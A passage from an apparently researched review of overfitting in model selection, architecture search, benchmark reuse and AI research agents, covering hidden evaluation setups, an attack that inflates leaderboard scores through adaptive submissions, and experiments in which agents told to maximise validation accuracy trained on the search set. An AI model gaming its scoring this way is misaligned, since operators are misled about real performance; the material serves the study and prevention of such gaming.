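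Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from a common shortcut, which is to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then estimate the error by cross-validation on those same data. They tuned only two hyperparameters, yet on all 13 data sets the shortcut gave a lower error estimate than nested evaluation, which retunes inside every fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points and was largest on a breast-cancer data set where three competing classifiers differed by only 0.2 points.

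Such a bias can also change which method appears best. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when they evaluated all of them honestly. When they evaluated one with another popular shortcut and the other two honestly, the first appeared significantly better.

Their real data sets were small, mostly with a few hundred training examples. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large published studies to see how often tuning goes wrong in general. They define *overtuning* as the true error of the current best-scoring candidate minus the lowest true error of any candidate that has held that position so far. Suppose a search promotes A, then B, then C, with true errors of 20%, 15% and 17%. Its overtuning is 2 points, because it replaced B with C. Regret would also count candidates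 that the search scored but never promoted.

To compare tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any promoted candidate achieved over the starting configuration, which is either the default or the first one tried. In the example this is 2/5, or 0.4. A value of 1 means the search lost everything it gained, and a value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting configuration.

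| Relative overtuning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| Below 0.1 (including none) | about 70% |
| Above 1 (worse than the starting point) | about 10% |

These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the measure divides by that improvement and is unreliable when it is near zero. Some of those runs may have done harm. If the default was already the best configuration and the search replaced it, the run is a pure false promotion, but the table omits it. The seven studies behind the average also varied widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs and ended worse than the starting point in more than 15%.

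Schneider and colleagues examined one of those two studies more closely, using 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Their statistical model suggests that going from 500 to 5,000 examples cuts the odds of overtuning by almost half. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation split, cuts them by more than a third. The choice of learning algorithm matters more, with odds five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a regularised linear model.

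Longer searches overtuned more often, but the fitted odds of overtuning leveled off after roughly 380 of the 500 configurations. That is reassuring for searches of this size, but the curve can't be reliably extrapolated to 5,000 configurations.

Adaptive search did not make overfitting much worse. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two programs that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The adaptive programs overtuned slightly more often, but by about a quarter less when they did. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues on 64 data sets, which found that the winning scores from an adaptive program were more inflated than those from random search, and that the inflation grew with the number of steps. The configurations the adaptive program chose were still slightly better on fresh data.

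Holding back a separate selection set to reduce overfitting leaves less data for the search, which can hurt when data are scarce. In a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned classifiers on 118 data sets, this made the final systems worse.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search automates choices about a network's design, such as which operations it contains and how they connect. In 2018 and 2019, papers regularly reported that new search methods had found better networks, but it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

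Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noticed that published comparisons had tried very few random architectures. One leading method, ENAS, had been compared with a single random architecture, and another, DARTS, with 8 on one task and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and stopped training unpromising candidates early, which let it try more than 300 architectures on a language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also tested a version in which all candidates share one set of trained weights, so that scoring a new one takes seconds.

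| Search method | CIFAR-10, average test error | Language task, test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as published with DARTS | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

On CIFAR-10, DARTS had a published advantage of 0.53 points over random search, but this shrinks to 0.27 points or less against the better baselines. On the language task, random search with shared weights beat DARTS, but a second run with other seeds did worse, at 56.5. The gap between these two runs was larger than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping. On CIFAR-10, the 2.85% in the table for the shared-weights version is the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%.

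Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from the leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. They could not exactly reproduce any of them, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or a record of the tuning. Without these, a reader can't tell how many attempts it took to get a published result.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the contributions of the search, the search space and the training recipe. They tested eight search methods on five image data sets. For each of the 40 combinations, they ran the search eight times, picked eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained all 16 with the same recipe. In 13 combinations, the architectures found by search were on average worse than the random ones.

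The pattern across data sets suggests that the search methods had overfitted to CIFAR-10, the benchmark on which their inventors had mostly tuned them. CNAS, the method with the largest gain on CIFAR-10, did worse than random choice on all four other data sets, and so did NAO. In these cases the search programs had overfitted, rather than the individual networks, because people had adjusted the programs until they worked on CIFAR-10.

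The training recipe affected accuracy far more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures with recipes ranging from a plain one to one with every popular trick, including longer training and altered copies of the images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than 3 percentage points between recipes, while no search beat random choice by more than 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one random architecture reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduced both a new search method and a better recipe could easily attribute the recipe's gain to the search.

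The search space also limited what any search could achieve. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best reached 97.56%. A perfect search of this space would have gained around half a point over a random pick.

Some of that half point is luck. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and roughly one pair of architectures in four swapped ranks. This implies seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points per run, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 architectures. The shrinkage formula would therefore keep about three quarters of the best architecture's lead, or 0.4 points.

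Researchers have since built tables that list the accuracy of every architecture in a fixed space, starting with NAS-Bench-101 in 2019. With such a table, anyone can run a search method hundreds of times using almost no compute and compare it with random search on equal terms. The tables address the problems of weak baselines and single runs, but they cover only small spaces in which someone has already trained every architecture.

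### Public test sets used for years

A research community that reuses a public test set resembles a slow automated research loop. Researchers publish scores, others build on the methods that scored well, and the test images stay the same. CIFAR-10 was the second most common data set at the main machine-learning conference of 2017, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). If this kind of reuse did serious harm in practice, the harm should have shown up on CIFAR-10.

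Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for overfitting by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then scored a broad range of existing models on the new sets. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

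Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new images were harder, rather than because of massive overfitting. The models ranked almost exactly the same on the new images, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If the community had been fitting the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they built on years of results from those images, but they lost the least.

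A 2020 reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues supports this for ImageNet. It traces much of the difficulty of the new test set, which was meant to detect overfitting, to a winner's curse in how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues had chosen images partly by how often crowd workers said an image matched its label. Only a few workers judged each image, so images with high measured agreement tended to have lower true agreement, and the selected images were harder than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

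Two image benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked at 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on one part of the hidden data. The final ranking uses another part, on which Kaggle scores the entries only once. A large drop from the public score to the final one would indicate that contestants had adapted to the leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data, models and contestants.

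Neither study shows that reusing a benchmark is harmless when differences are small. Recht and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, and such a ranking can stay stable despite considerable noise. A research loop usually has to decide whether a 0.2-point gain is real. The architecture results, where a new seed reordered one pair in four, are a better guide to that decision than the stable ImageNet ranking.

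The studies also provide little evidence about metric error, because the rebuilt test sets came from the same kinds of source and used the same definition of a correct answer as the old ones.

### Why reuse did less harm than it could have

In theory, reuse can do a great deal of damage. Suppose someone scores t models on n test items and wants to know how far a score might be from the truth. If all the models are fixed in advance, the worst error grows roughly as √(ln t / n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, that is 2.6 points. If each model may depend on all earlier scores, the standard guarantee weakens to about √(t/n), as Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out. With the same numbers, this is 32 points. (Both figures ignore constant factors.)

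A simple attack shows that the larger figure reflects inflation that can occur, not just a weakness of the proof. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses on 10,000 yes-or-no items, the luckiest set will score about 51.6%. They can do better by using all the scores. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, so that all the sets are slightly better than chance on these items, and let the 1,000 sets vote on each item. The vote scores about 60%, but it would score 50% on new items because the guesses were random. Adaptive reuse can therefore produce five or six times as much inflation as picking the best of the same 1,000 candidates.

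Researchers do not submit random guesses, and their reuse of test sets caused less overfitting for at least three reasons. One is that their models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that contemporary image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and showed in theory and experiment that this lets a test set be reused more times before it is overfit. Similar models share most of the noise in their scores, so selecting the best one exploits little of it. The paper adds that higher accuracy also helps, so overfitting can become harder as models improve. It left open whether models are as similar outside image classification.

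The number of possible answers also matters. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved limits on how much an attacker who knows nothing about the labels can inflate a score, and these limits tighten as the number of classes grows. The guessing example suggests why. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right once in a thousand times, and the luckiest of 1,000 sets of guesses beats the average by about 0.1 points, compared with 1.6 for yes-or-no questions. The attacker therefore learns much less from each score. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, items and scored models.

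An attacker who has a good classifier has an advantage, because for most images it narrows 1,000 classes to a few plausible ones. Feldman and colleagues explored this in experiments. The protection from having many classes therefore probably weakens as models improve, which works against the benefit of higher accuracy that Mania and colleagues describe. Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning on two-class tasks than on tasks with many classes, but the studies they reanalysed also scored the two kinds of task with different metrics, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

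The pessimistic guarantee allows for an analyst who remembers every score and uses it as effectively as possible to bias the result. Zrnic and Hardt note that people have long objected that natural analysts aren't adversarial, but it is hard to say precisely what makes them more benign. They propose modeling the analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new result. The analyst might, for example, gradually forget old results or cling to early ones. Under such restrictions, the guarantees lie between the two formulas above. This shows how an analyst's limited memory could protect a test set, but it doesn't establish how limited real researchers' memory is.

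Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, accept that little overfitting has been observed and favour the further explanation that successful strategies can be described in a few words.

### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Some leaderboards have fared worse. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. The prompts are always new, so nobody can memorise the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) nevertheless found systematic distortions. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model before its release and published only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which reviews these findings, adds that the site showed closed commercial models to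 voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The owners of closed models therefore collected far more data on what Arena's visitors like.

Private testing of this kind is best-of-N selection. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a noise of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high. On a fixed test set, the variants' errors are correlated because they share the same items, which reduces this inflation. Here the variants are compared on different prompts, so that correlation is mostly missing.

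The site's operators rejected the criticism when it appeared. They said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, that testing more variants than a competitor is not unfair, and that the highest-scoring variant may really be the best. The last point is partly right, because variants differ in quality and some of the winner's lead is real. New votes after the release would also gradually remove the part due to luck.

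But the operators' rule had failed only weeks earlier. In April 2025, Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, took second place. When the version that Meta had released to the public joined the leaderboard, it came 32nd. Luck can't account for a gap that large. Meta had picked and tuned a variant for what voters reward, so fresh votes from the same kind of visitor would have confirmed its high rating.

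Singh and colleagues thought some of the problems had built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies, and they did not accuse the organisers of bad faith. They sent the organisers their recommendations before publication.

### Which of these protections does a research loop have?

A research loop that tries thousands of candidates has only some of the protections against overfitting that human benchmark use has, and it can lose more depending on how its operators set it up.

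Similarity among candidates is the protection against overfitting most likely to carry over to automated research loops. In the preprint on prompt selection, prompts written by a language model were even less diverse than handwritten ones, so a loop's candidates may well share most of their noise.

The ratio of candidates to test items is much less favourable in automated loops. In the forest-cover loop, up to 1,600 candidates were scored on a search set of as few as 2,000 examples. The rough formula gives an error of 6 points for candidates fixed in advance and 89 points for adaptive ones, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Actual inflation would be far smaller, but the operator has to rely on the loop behaving like a natural analyst. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit each day, whereas a loop has no such limit unless its operators impose one.

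Whether the number of possible answers protects against overfitting depends on the task. Guessing the exact result of a long calculation is even harder than guessing one of 1,000 classes, but a yes-or-no label or a vote between two answers gives no such protection.

A loop differs most from a research community in its memory. An agent can store every score it receives and consult them all before each proposal, which removes the forgetting that Zrnic and Hardt use to explain milder overfitting. A Kaggle contestant learns one number per submission, but many loops also let the agent see which items it got wrong. The agent can then write special cases for individual items without needing a thousand submissions. Bertran and colleagues could reliably make agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs.

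The architecture searches were also protected by something that looked like a weakness at the time, which was that every candidate in the space was decent. A bad choice did little harm, since the worst of the 214 random architectures was only 1.4 points less accurate than the best. An agent that can rewrite the training code has far more room to find both real improvements and leaks than a program that chooses among eight operations.

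Human benchmark use also had an unplanned check, because other groups retrained published methods on their own data, and methods that worked only on the original benchmark tended to fall out of use. In an automated loop, the next candidate builds on a wrongly promoted change within minutes. No result from outside the search set will reveal the error unless the operators keep a sealed test set or rerun promoted changes themselves.

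## Do AI research agents overfit the data they are scored on?

Since 2025, several groups have run AI research agents on problems with a sealed test set, which let them compare the score an agent worked towards with its result on fresh data. The agents overfitted badly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how the operators set up the scoring.

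### Agents that score themselves

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) uses MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. An agent receives a competition's data and has 24 hours to produce predictions, which win a medal if they would have ranked high enough among the human entries. In the baseline agent, AIDE, a language model drafts a few solutions and then keeps improving or repairing one of them. Each solution includes its own scoring code, which runs five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The search builds on the solution with the best reported score, but no central program ensures that all solutions are scored the same way.

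Toledo and colleagues calculated how many medals their agents would have won if the agents had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the best validation score. The medal rate on 22 competitions would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. For comparison, their best new agent design raised the medal rate by 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

The gap of 9 to 13 points overstates what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score is also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose an agent writes 50 equally good solutions whose true level is just below the bronze threshold. A few will cross it on the test set by luck, so choosing by test score wins a medal even though none of the solutions is better than the others. A selection rule that doesn't use test scores could recover only part of the gap.

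Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta, many of whom also worked on the earlier study, report that the agents' performance in that study declined over long runs, and they reproduced the decline.

### A fixed yardstick that the agent cannot see

Their new agent, AIRA2, uses a scoring procedure that they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

1. Before the search begins, the operators randomly split the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search set and 10% for the selection set. Every candidate in every run uses the same split.
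2. The agents see the labels of the training data only.
3. When an agent submits a candidate, a separate program runs it in its own container and computes its score on the search set. The agent learns the score and nothing else.
4. When time is up, the program picks the final submission by its score on the selection set.

This costs the agent a fifth of its training data, and AIRA2 does not retrain the winner on the full data before submitting it.

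Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on 30 competitions, with three seeds each and eight GPUs. They measured its percentile rank, the percentage of other leaderboard entries that its submission beats. They then removed one component at a time.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
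| Hidden evaluation, but every candidate starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With self-scoring, two more days of computing did not improve performance. The half-point drop is far too small to count as a decline, since the standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, but the group's plot of performance over time shows an early peak followed by a fall.

The advantage of hidden evaluation is 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text. It is large in both, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible reason is that the self-scoring and hidden-evaluation versions cover different runs. The medal rates listed for the self-scoring version are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests 101 runs, whereas 30 competitions with three seeds make 90.

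The last row of the table makes self-scoring look even worse. At 72 hours, agents that started from scratch every time were 9 points ahead of agents that used unreliable scores to build on earlier candidates. The gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance, but it fits the idea that a loop can do worse by learning from its scores than by ignoring them if the scores are bad enough.

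### Was it noise or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that "evaluation noise" caused the decline in earlier work and that the agents had not memorised their data. They argue that if an agent overfits the search set, and its final submission is also chosen by search-set score, its test performance should eventually fall. In their runs, test performance kept improving when submissions were chosen this way, and choosing by selection-set score instead made only a marginal difference.

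This is good evidence that adaptive reuse did little harm in their runs. It does less to explain why self-scoring agents stalled. If each candidate draws its own validation split, the scores share less noise than they would on a fixed split, so the winner's curse gets stronger. Cawley and Talbot described the same curse in 2010 as overfitting in model selection, so "noise" and "overfitting" partly refer to the same effect.

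Noise may also be an incomplete explanation. Cross-validation scores a candidate on all the labelled examples, ten times as many as the hidden search set contains. Where the agents did this properly, their scores should have had about a third of the sampling noise, yet they did much worse. Metric error, meaning scoring code that was wrong or measured different things for different candidates, would explain this better. The group did find a bug in one agent's scoring code that gave perfect validation scores whatever the split. Like the leaking candidate described earlier, a solution with such a bug ranks first and stays there.

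The experiment can't show how much of the 20 points comes from luck and how much from faulty scores, because the self-scoring version lacks the fixed split, the hidden labels, the external scoring and the separate selection set all at once. Only the selection set was tested on its own, and it contributed little. Adding the other three one at a time would distinguish the two causes.

Even with hidden evaluation, the final submission ranked about 4 points below the one with the best test score. Part of that gap is again luck on the test set. The group also warns that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more compute. A single-GPU agent evaluates only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier competitions, so eight agents would produce at most a few hundred in three days, far fewer than a loop can score on a task that takes little compute.

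### Passing a strategy through 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues ran longer searches with three agents, all using Claude Opus, and asked how much information about the search set ends up in the winning strategy.

The *explorer* spends up to several hundred rounds improving a training script. After each round it sees one number, its score on the search set. The experimenters record a checkpoint whenever that score reaches a new high. A second agent, the *compressor*, reads the explorer's complete log and summarizes it in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The *reproducer* receives this summary and the training data, writes its own script, and trains a model without seeing any scores on the search set. If the explorer's lead came from quirks of the search set, the reproducer should not be able to reproduce it.

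The experiment covered eight data sets, including census records, film-review sentiment, photographs and a language-modelling task. For 38 of the 41 checkpoints, a reproducer with a 32-token summary matched the explorer's score or came within 5% of it, and doubling the summary to 64 tokens also gave 38. The three failures were on the photograph collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the language-modelling task, a recipe with about 30 non-default choices could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one. With an empty summary, reproducers only reached about the level of the explorer's first round.

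A tolerance of 5% is generous, though. On the film-review task, the best model in a companion run scored 94.3%, so anything above 89.5% would pass, and the reproducers scored 91.1% with an empty summary. On the census task, the best score was 81.9%, so the pass mark would be 77.8%, and the reproducers scored 79.2% with an empty summary. We therefore learn little about the summaries from the successes on those two data sets. A synthetic gene-expression task is a better test, because the reproducers scored only 62% with an empty summary, against a best score of 75%. All four checkpoints passed on that task.

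More directly, the explorer's scores on all eight data sets stayed close together between the search set and a sealed test set throughout the search.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

The theory behind the experiment counts the possible summaries. If someone fixes one model in advance and scores it on n items, the chance that the score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Now suppose that the search set can influence the reproducer's model only through the summary, and that only M different summaries are possible. Then at most M different models can ever come out. The chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most M times the chance for one. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

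ε = √(ln(2M / 0.05) / (2n))

The limit on overfitting does not depend on whether the explorer scored ten models or ten thousand, as long as the result fits into the summary. A summary of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 530 bits, which is too few to encode the labels of 5,000 images in ten classes, since those take more than 16,000 bits.

The formula gives a weak error bar. With the same vocabulary and length, ε is about 6 points for 50,000 items and 20 points for 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call it loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, while real summaries use a small stock of machine-learning shorthand. The formula also covers only the reproducer's model. The fact that a short summary is enough to match the explorer suggests, but does not prove, that the explorer's own model is sound too.

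Large search sets may explain much of the good result without any theory of short descriptions. The census task had 50,000 items in its search set, and CIFAR-10 had 5,000 images. For 300 equally good candidates with independent errors, the winner's curse formula gives an inflation of about half a point on the census task and about one point on CIFAR-10. Both figures would be lower if the candidates were similar. With sets this large, even a loop that did nothing to avoid overfitting would have shown little of it, unless adaptive reuse had added much more inflation than luck alone.

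In the companion run mentioned above, the explorer was told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. It performed no worse, which suggests that it was not exploiting the fine detail of its scores.

### Making agents overfit on purpose

To check that their test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy and let it read the search set, including the labels. On five of the eight tasks they also shrank that set, to as few as 200 images, and on two of those they added wrong labels that rewarded memorising.

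The explorers responded by training on the search set. Some fine-tuned the finished model on it, some mixed it into the training data, and others ran a second training phase on it alone. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the search set than on the sealed test set. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64.

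The perfect detection rate is less impressive given the test's thresholds. A reproducer that cannot see the search set will usually score close to the explorer's true performance, so an explorer score more than 10% above that level will nearly always be more than 5% above the reproducer's score. The test was also designed to detect only gross cheating. A checkpoint with a 7% gap counted as honest, so a few of the six false alarms may have been real but milder overfitting.

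The check is still useful because it needs no fresh labels. The operators score the reproducer on the same search set as the explorer, and a lower score for the reproducer is a warning sign. This requires one more training run, which takes little compute for a small model and a lot for a large one.

The experiment doesn't show which change made the agents overfit. On three tasks the search set kept its full size and labels, so overfitting didn't require a small or noisy set. Every exploit required access to the search data during training, but the agents got that access and the new instructions together, so we don't know how often agents with access would overfit under neutral instructions.

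### What the model already knows

The argument from short descriptions fails if the language model has already seen the evaluation data, because the search set can then influence the result by routes other than the summary. A three-word summary can convey far more than three words' worth of information if it leads the reproducer to recall something it memorised.

Several of the eight data sets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have been public for years. A modern language model was probably trained on hundreds of papers about which recipes score well on CIFAR-10's test images. It can benefit from them without remembering any labels, because the famous recipes came out of a decade of researchers adaptively reusing those images. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer some evidence against it. Their explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model,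 and very short summaries failed. Bertran and colleagues also barred pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where the pretraining data might overlap with the search set.

They also point to the small gaps between scores on the search set and the sealed test set, but this is weaker evidence. For most tasks, they made both sets by randomly splitting the standard evaluation set in half, so a model that had memorized the public set would do equally well on both halves and the gap would stay small. The gene-expression task doesn't have this problem because they generated the data themselves. Its good results are therefore stronger evidence than those on the image sets. For the other tasks, the proper remedy is to test on data collected after the language model's training ended, as they recommend.

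MLE-bench has the same weakness. Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are online, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that a longer search may simply give the model more chances to recall one.

### Small gaps on research tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a model more robust or better at protecting private data. Each agent ran three times on each task, for 324 runs of 100 experiments each. All agents used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and the same tools for editing and running code, so only their search strategies differed. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end, the framework scored the version with the best validation result once on a sealed test set.

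The scores below are fractions of each metric's full range, so 0.03 corresponds to 3 points of accuracy.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement on the test set | Mean gap between validation and test improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search with written notes | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score rises | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 0.027 |
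| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate lines of work | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The gaps are 13% to 30% of the improvement, so on average most of the improvement was real. Autoresearch, the simplest loop, keeps every gain on the validation set, however small, but its gap is in the middle of the range. Across all runs, the size of the gap did not correlate significantly with the improvement on the test set.

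These gaps are hard to interpret as overfitting. Zou and colleagues ignore the sign of the difference, so a run that did better on the test set than on validation also adds to the gap. Some of the gap is therefore measurement noise that would exist without selection. They also count any result below the starting system as zero, so if a loop promoted a change that made the system worse, the gap includes the apparent improvement but not the damage. The first choice inflates the gap and the second shrinks it, and the averages don't show which effect is larger.

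### Hundreds of experiments on 65 forecasts

The clearest case of overfitting without cheating comes from economics, where data are scarce. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) used an adapted version of Autoresearch on a problem from one of his earlier studies, combining the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A plain average is notoriously hard to beat. The agent could edit a single script, a fixed program scored the script on 65 quarterly forecasts up to the end of 2016, and a log recorded every attempt.

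Shin ran the search three times, for 661 experiments in total. He assembled the data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches were finished, so no file with these numbers existed while the agents were working. The table gives the forecast error relative to that of the plain average, so a value below 1 means a smaller error.

| Method | Experiments | Search data | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
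|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best rule from the earlier study | – | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

All three runs beat the average by a wide margin on the data they searched. On the new data, Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their advantage, and Run 3 did worse than the average. Without the four pandemic quarters of 2020, Run 1 keeps nearly all of its advantage and Run 2 keeps about half. With so few quarters, none of the advantages is statistically significant, and Shin advises reading the tests as descriptive.

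He also tested intermediate versions. Most of Run 2's lead came from one idea, correcting each forecast by part of the most recent error. This cut the relative error from 0.869 to 0.510 on the search data and from 0.990 to 0.811 on the new data. In the last phase of Run 3, however, blending in a second method improved the search score from 0.869 to 0.808 but worsened the result on new data from 1.020 to 1.089.

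Human tuning did not do better on these data. In the earlier study, the researchers reported a relative error of 0.930 for their main method, using the best settings chosen with hindsight. With the same settings, its relative error on the new quarters was 1.065.

Shin's result has three limitations. Economic growth behaved differently from 2017 to 2025 than it did before, so some of the loss may come from that change rather than from overfitting. Shin notes that the language model may also know how the euro area grew after 2016, and he therefore calls the new data a guardrail rather than proof. Anyone who now adopts Run 2 because it did best on the new quarters is picking the best of three, so 0.811 probably slightly overstates its performance.

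### When more attempts look like a better system

Other research keeps the language model fixed and has an agent improve its *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model works. Earlier papers on this "harness evolution" often reported results on the same tasks used to search for better harnesses. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with simpler methods given the same computing budget, using 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three language models. Every method got five attempts per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. In the last two columns, the methods could use the tasks' own automated tests as feedback and to choose among attempts.

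| Method | No test results | With test results, one answer | With test results, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Original harness, each attempt revises the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| A harness evolved for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

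The 11-point gap between the first row and the 79.0 does not show that evolution improved the harness, because five attempts with the original harness solve even more tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds rewards luck. A system with an independent 50% chance on every task would solve 97% of them this way. When the evolved harness gets a single answer per task, its advantage over the original is 2.1 points. That is within the noise, since the unchanged harness with the smallest model scored 59.4 in one experiment and 56.9 in the other.

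Wang and colleagues also tested evolved harnesses on tasks that the search had not used and found that their gains carried over only to a limited extent. Those gains seem to have been small to begin with.

Evolution did better on long video-game-like tasks, where adapting the harness to each game beat repeated revision under the same budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a second set of games. A harness that fits one game too closely to be useful elsewhere would be overfitted if the aim were a general tool. Here the aim was to do well at that one game, so the close fit helped.

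### The conditions under which agents overfit

Access to the evaluation data matters most, followed by control over the scoring. Agents that could read the evaluation data trained on it, while agents that received only scores from a separate program showed no large gaps on any of Bertran and colleagues' eight data sets. The self-scoring agents never used the test set but still stalled, because the search followed scores that were not comparable between candidates. Operators can fix both problems through engineering before the search starts.

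Scarce data are harder to fix. Shin's runs, with more than three experiments for every forecast in the search set, lost much of their gain, while the explorers, with at least ten items for every experiment, lost almost none. The tasks differ in so many other ways that this ratio can't fully explain the gap, but the pattern is consistent with older results on hyperparameter search, where overfitting was worst on small data sets.

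All of these searches stopped after a few hundred candidates. In a loop that scores tens of thousands, luck would inflate the best score only slightly more, but the effect of adaptive reuse could grow much faster, and none of these experiments measured it at that scale. With a tolerance of 5% or 10%, or a test set of 36 quarters, the measurements are also too coarse to show whether a single promotion worth 0.3 points was a real improvement. Almost all the promotions in a loop that runs for weeks may be that small.

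## What happens when agents improve the metric but not the goal?

When Shin scored his winning forecast rules on new quarters, much of their lead disappeared, which revealed the problem. Testing on fresh items from the same benchmark doesn't reveal metric error, because the error repeats on those items.

### Why harder selection can stop helping

If the error in a score follows a bell curve, scoring more candidates keeps producing better winners, even though the winning score becomes more inflated. Often, though, most candidates have almost no error and a few, such as a program that reads the answers, have an enormous amount. Such a distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

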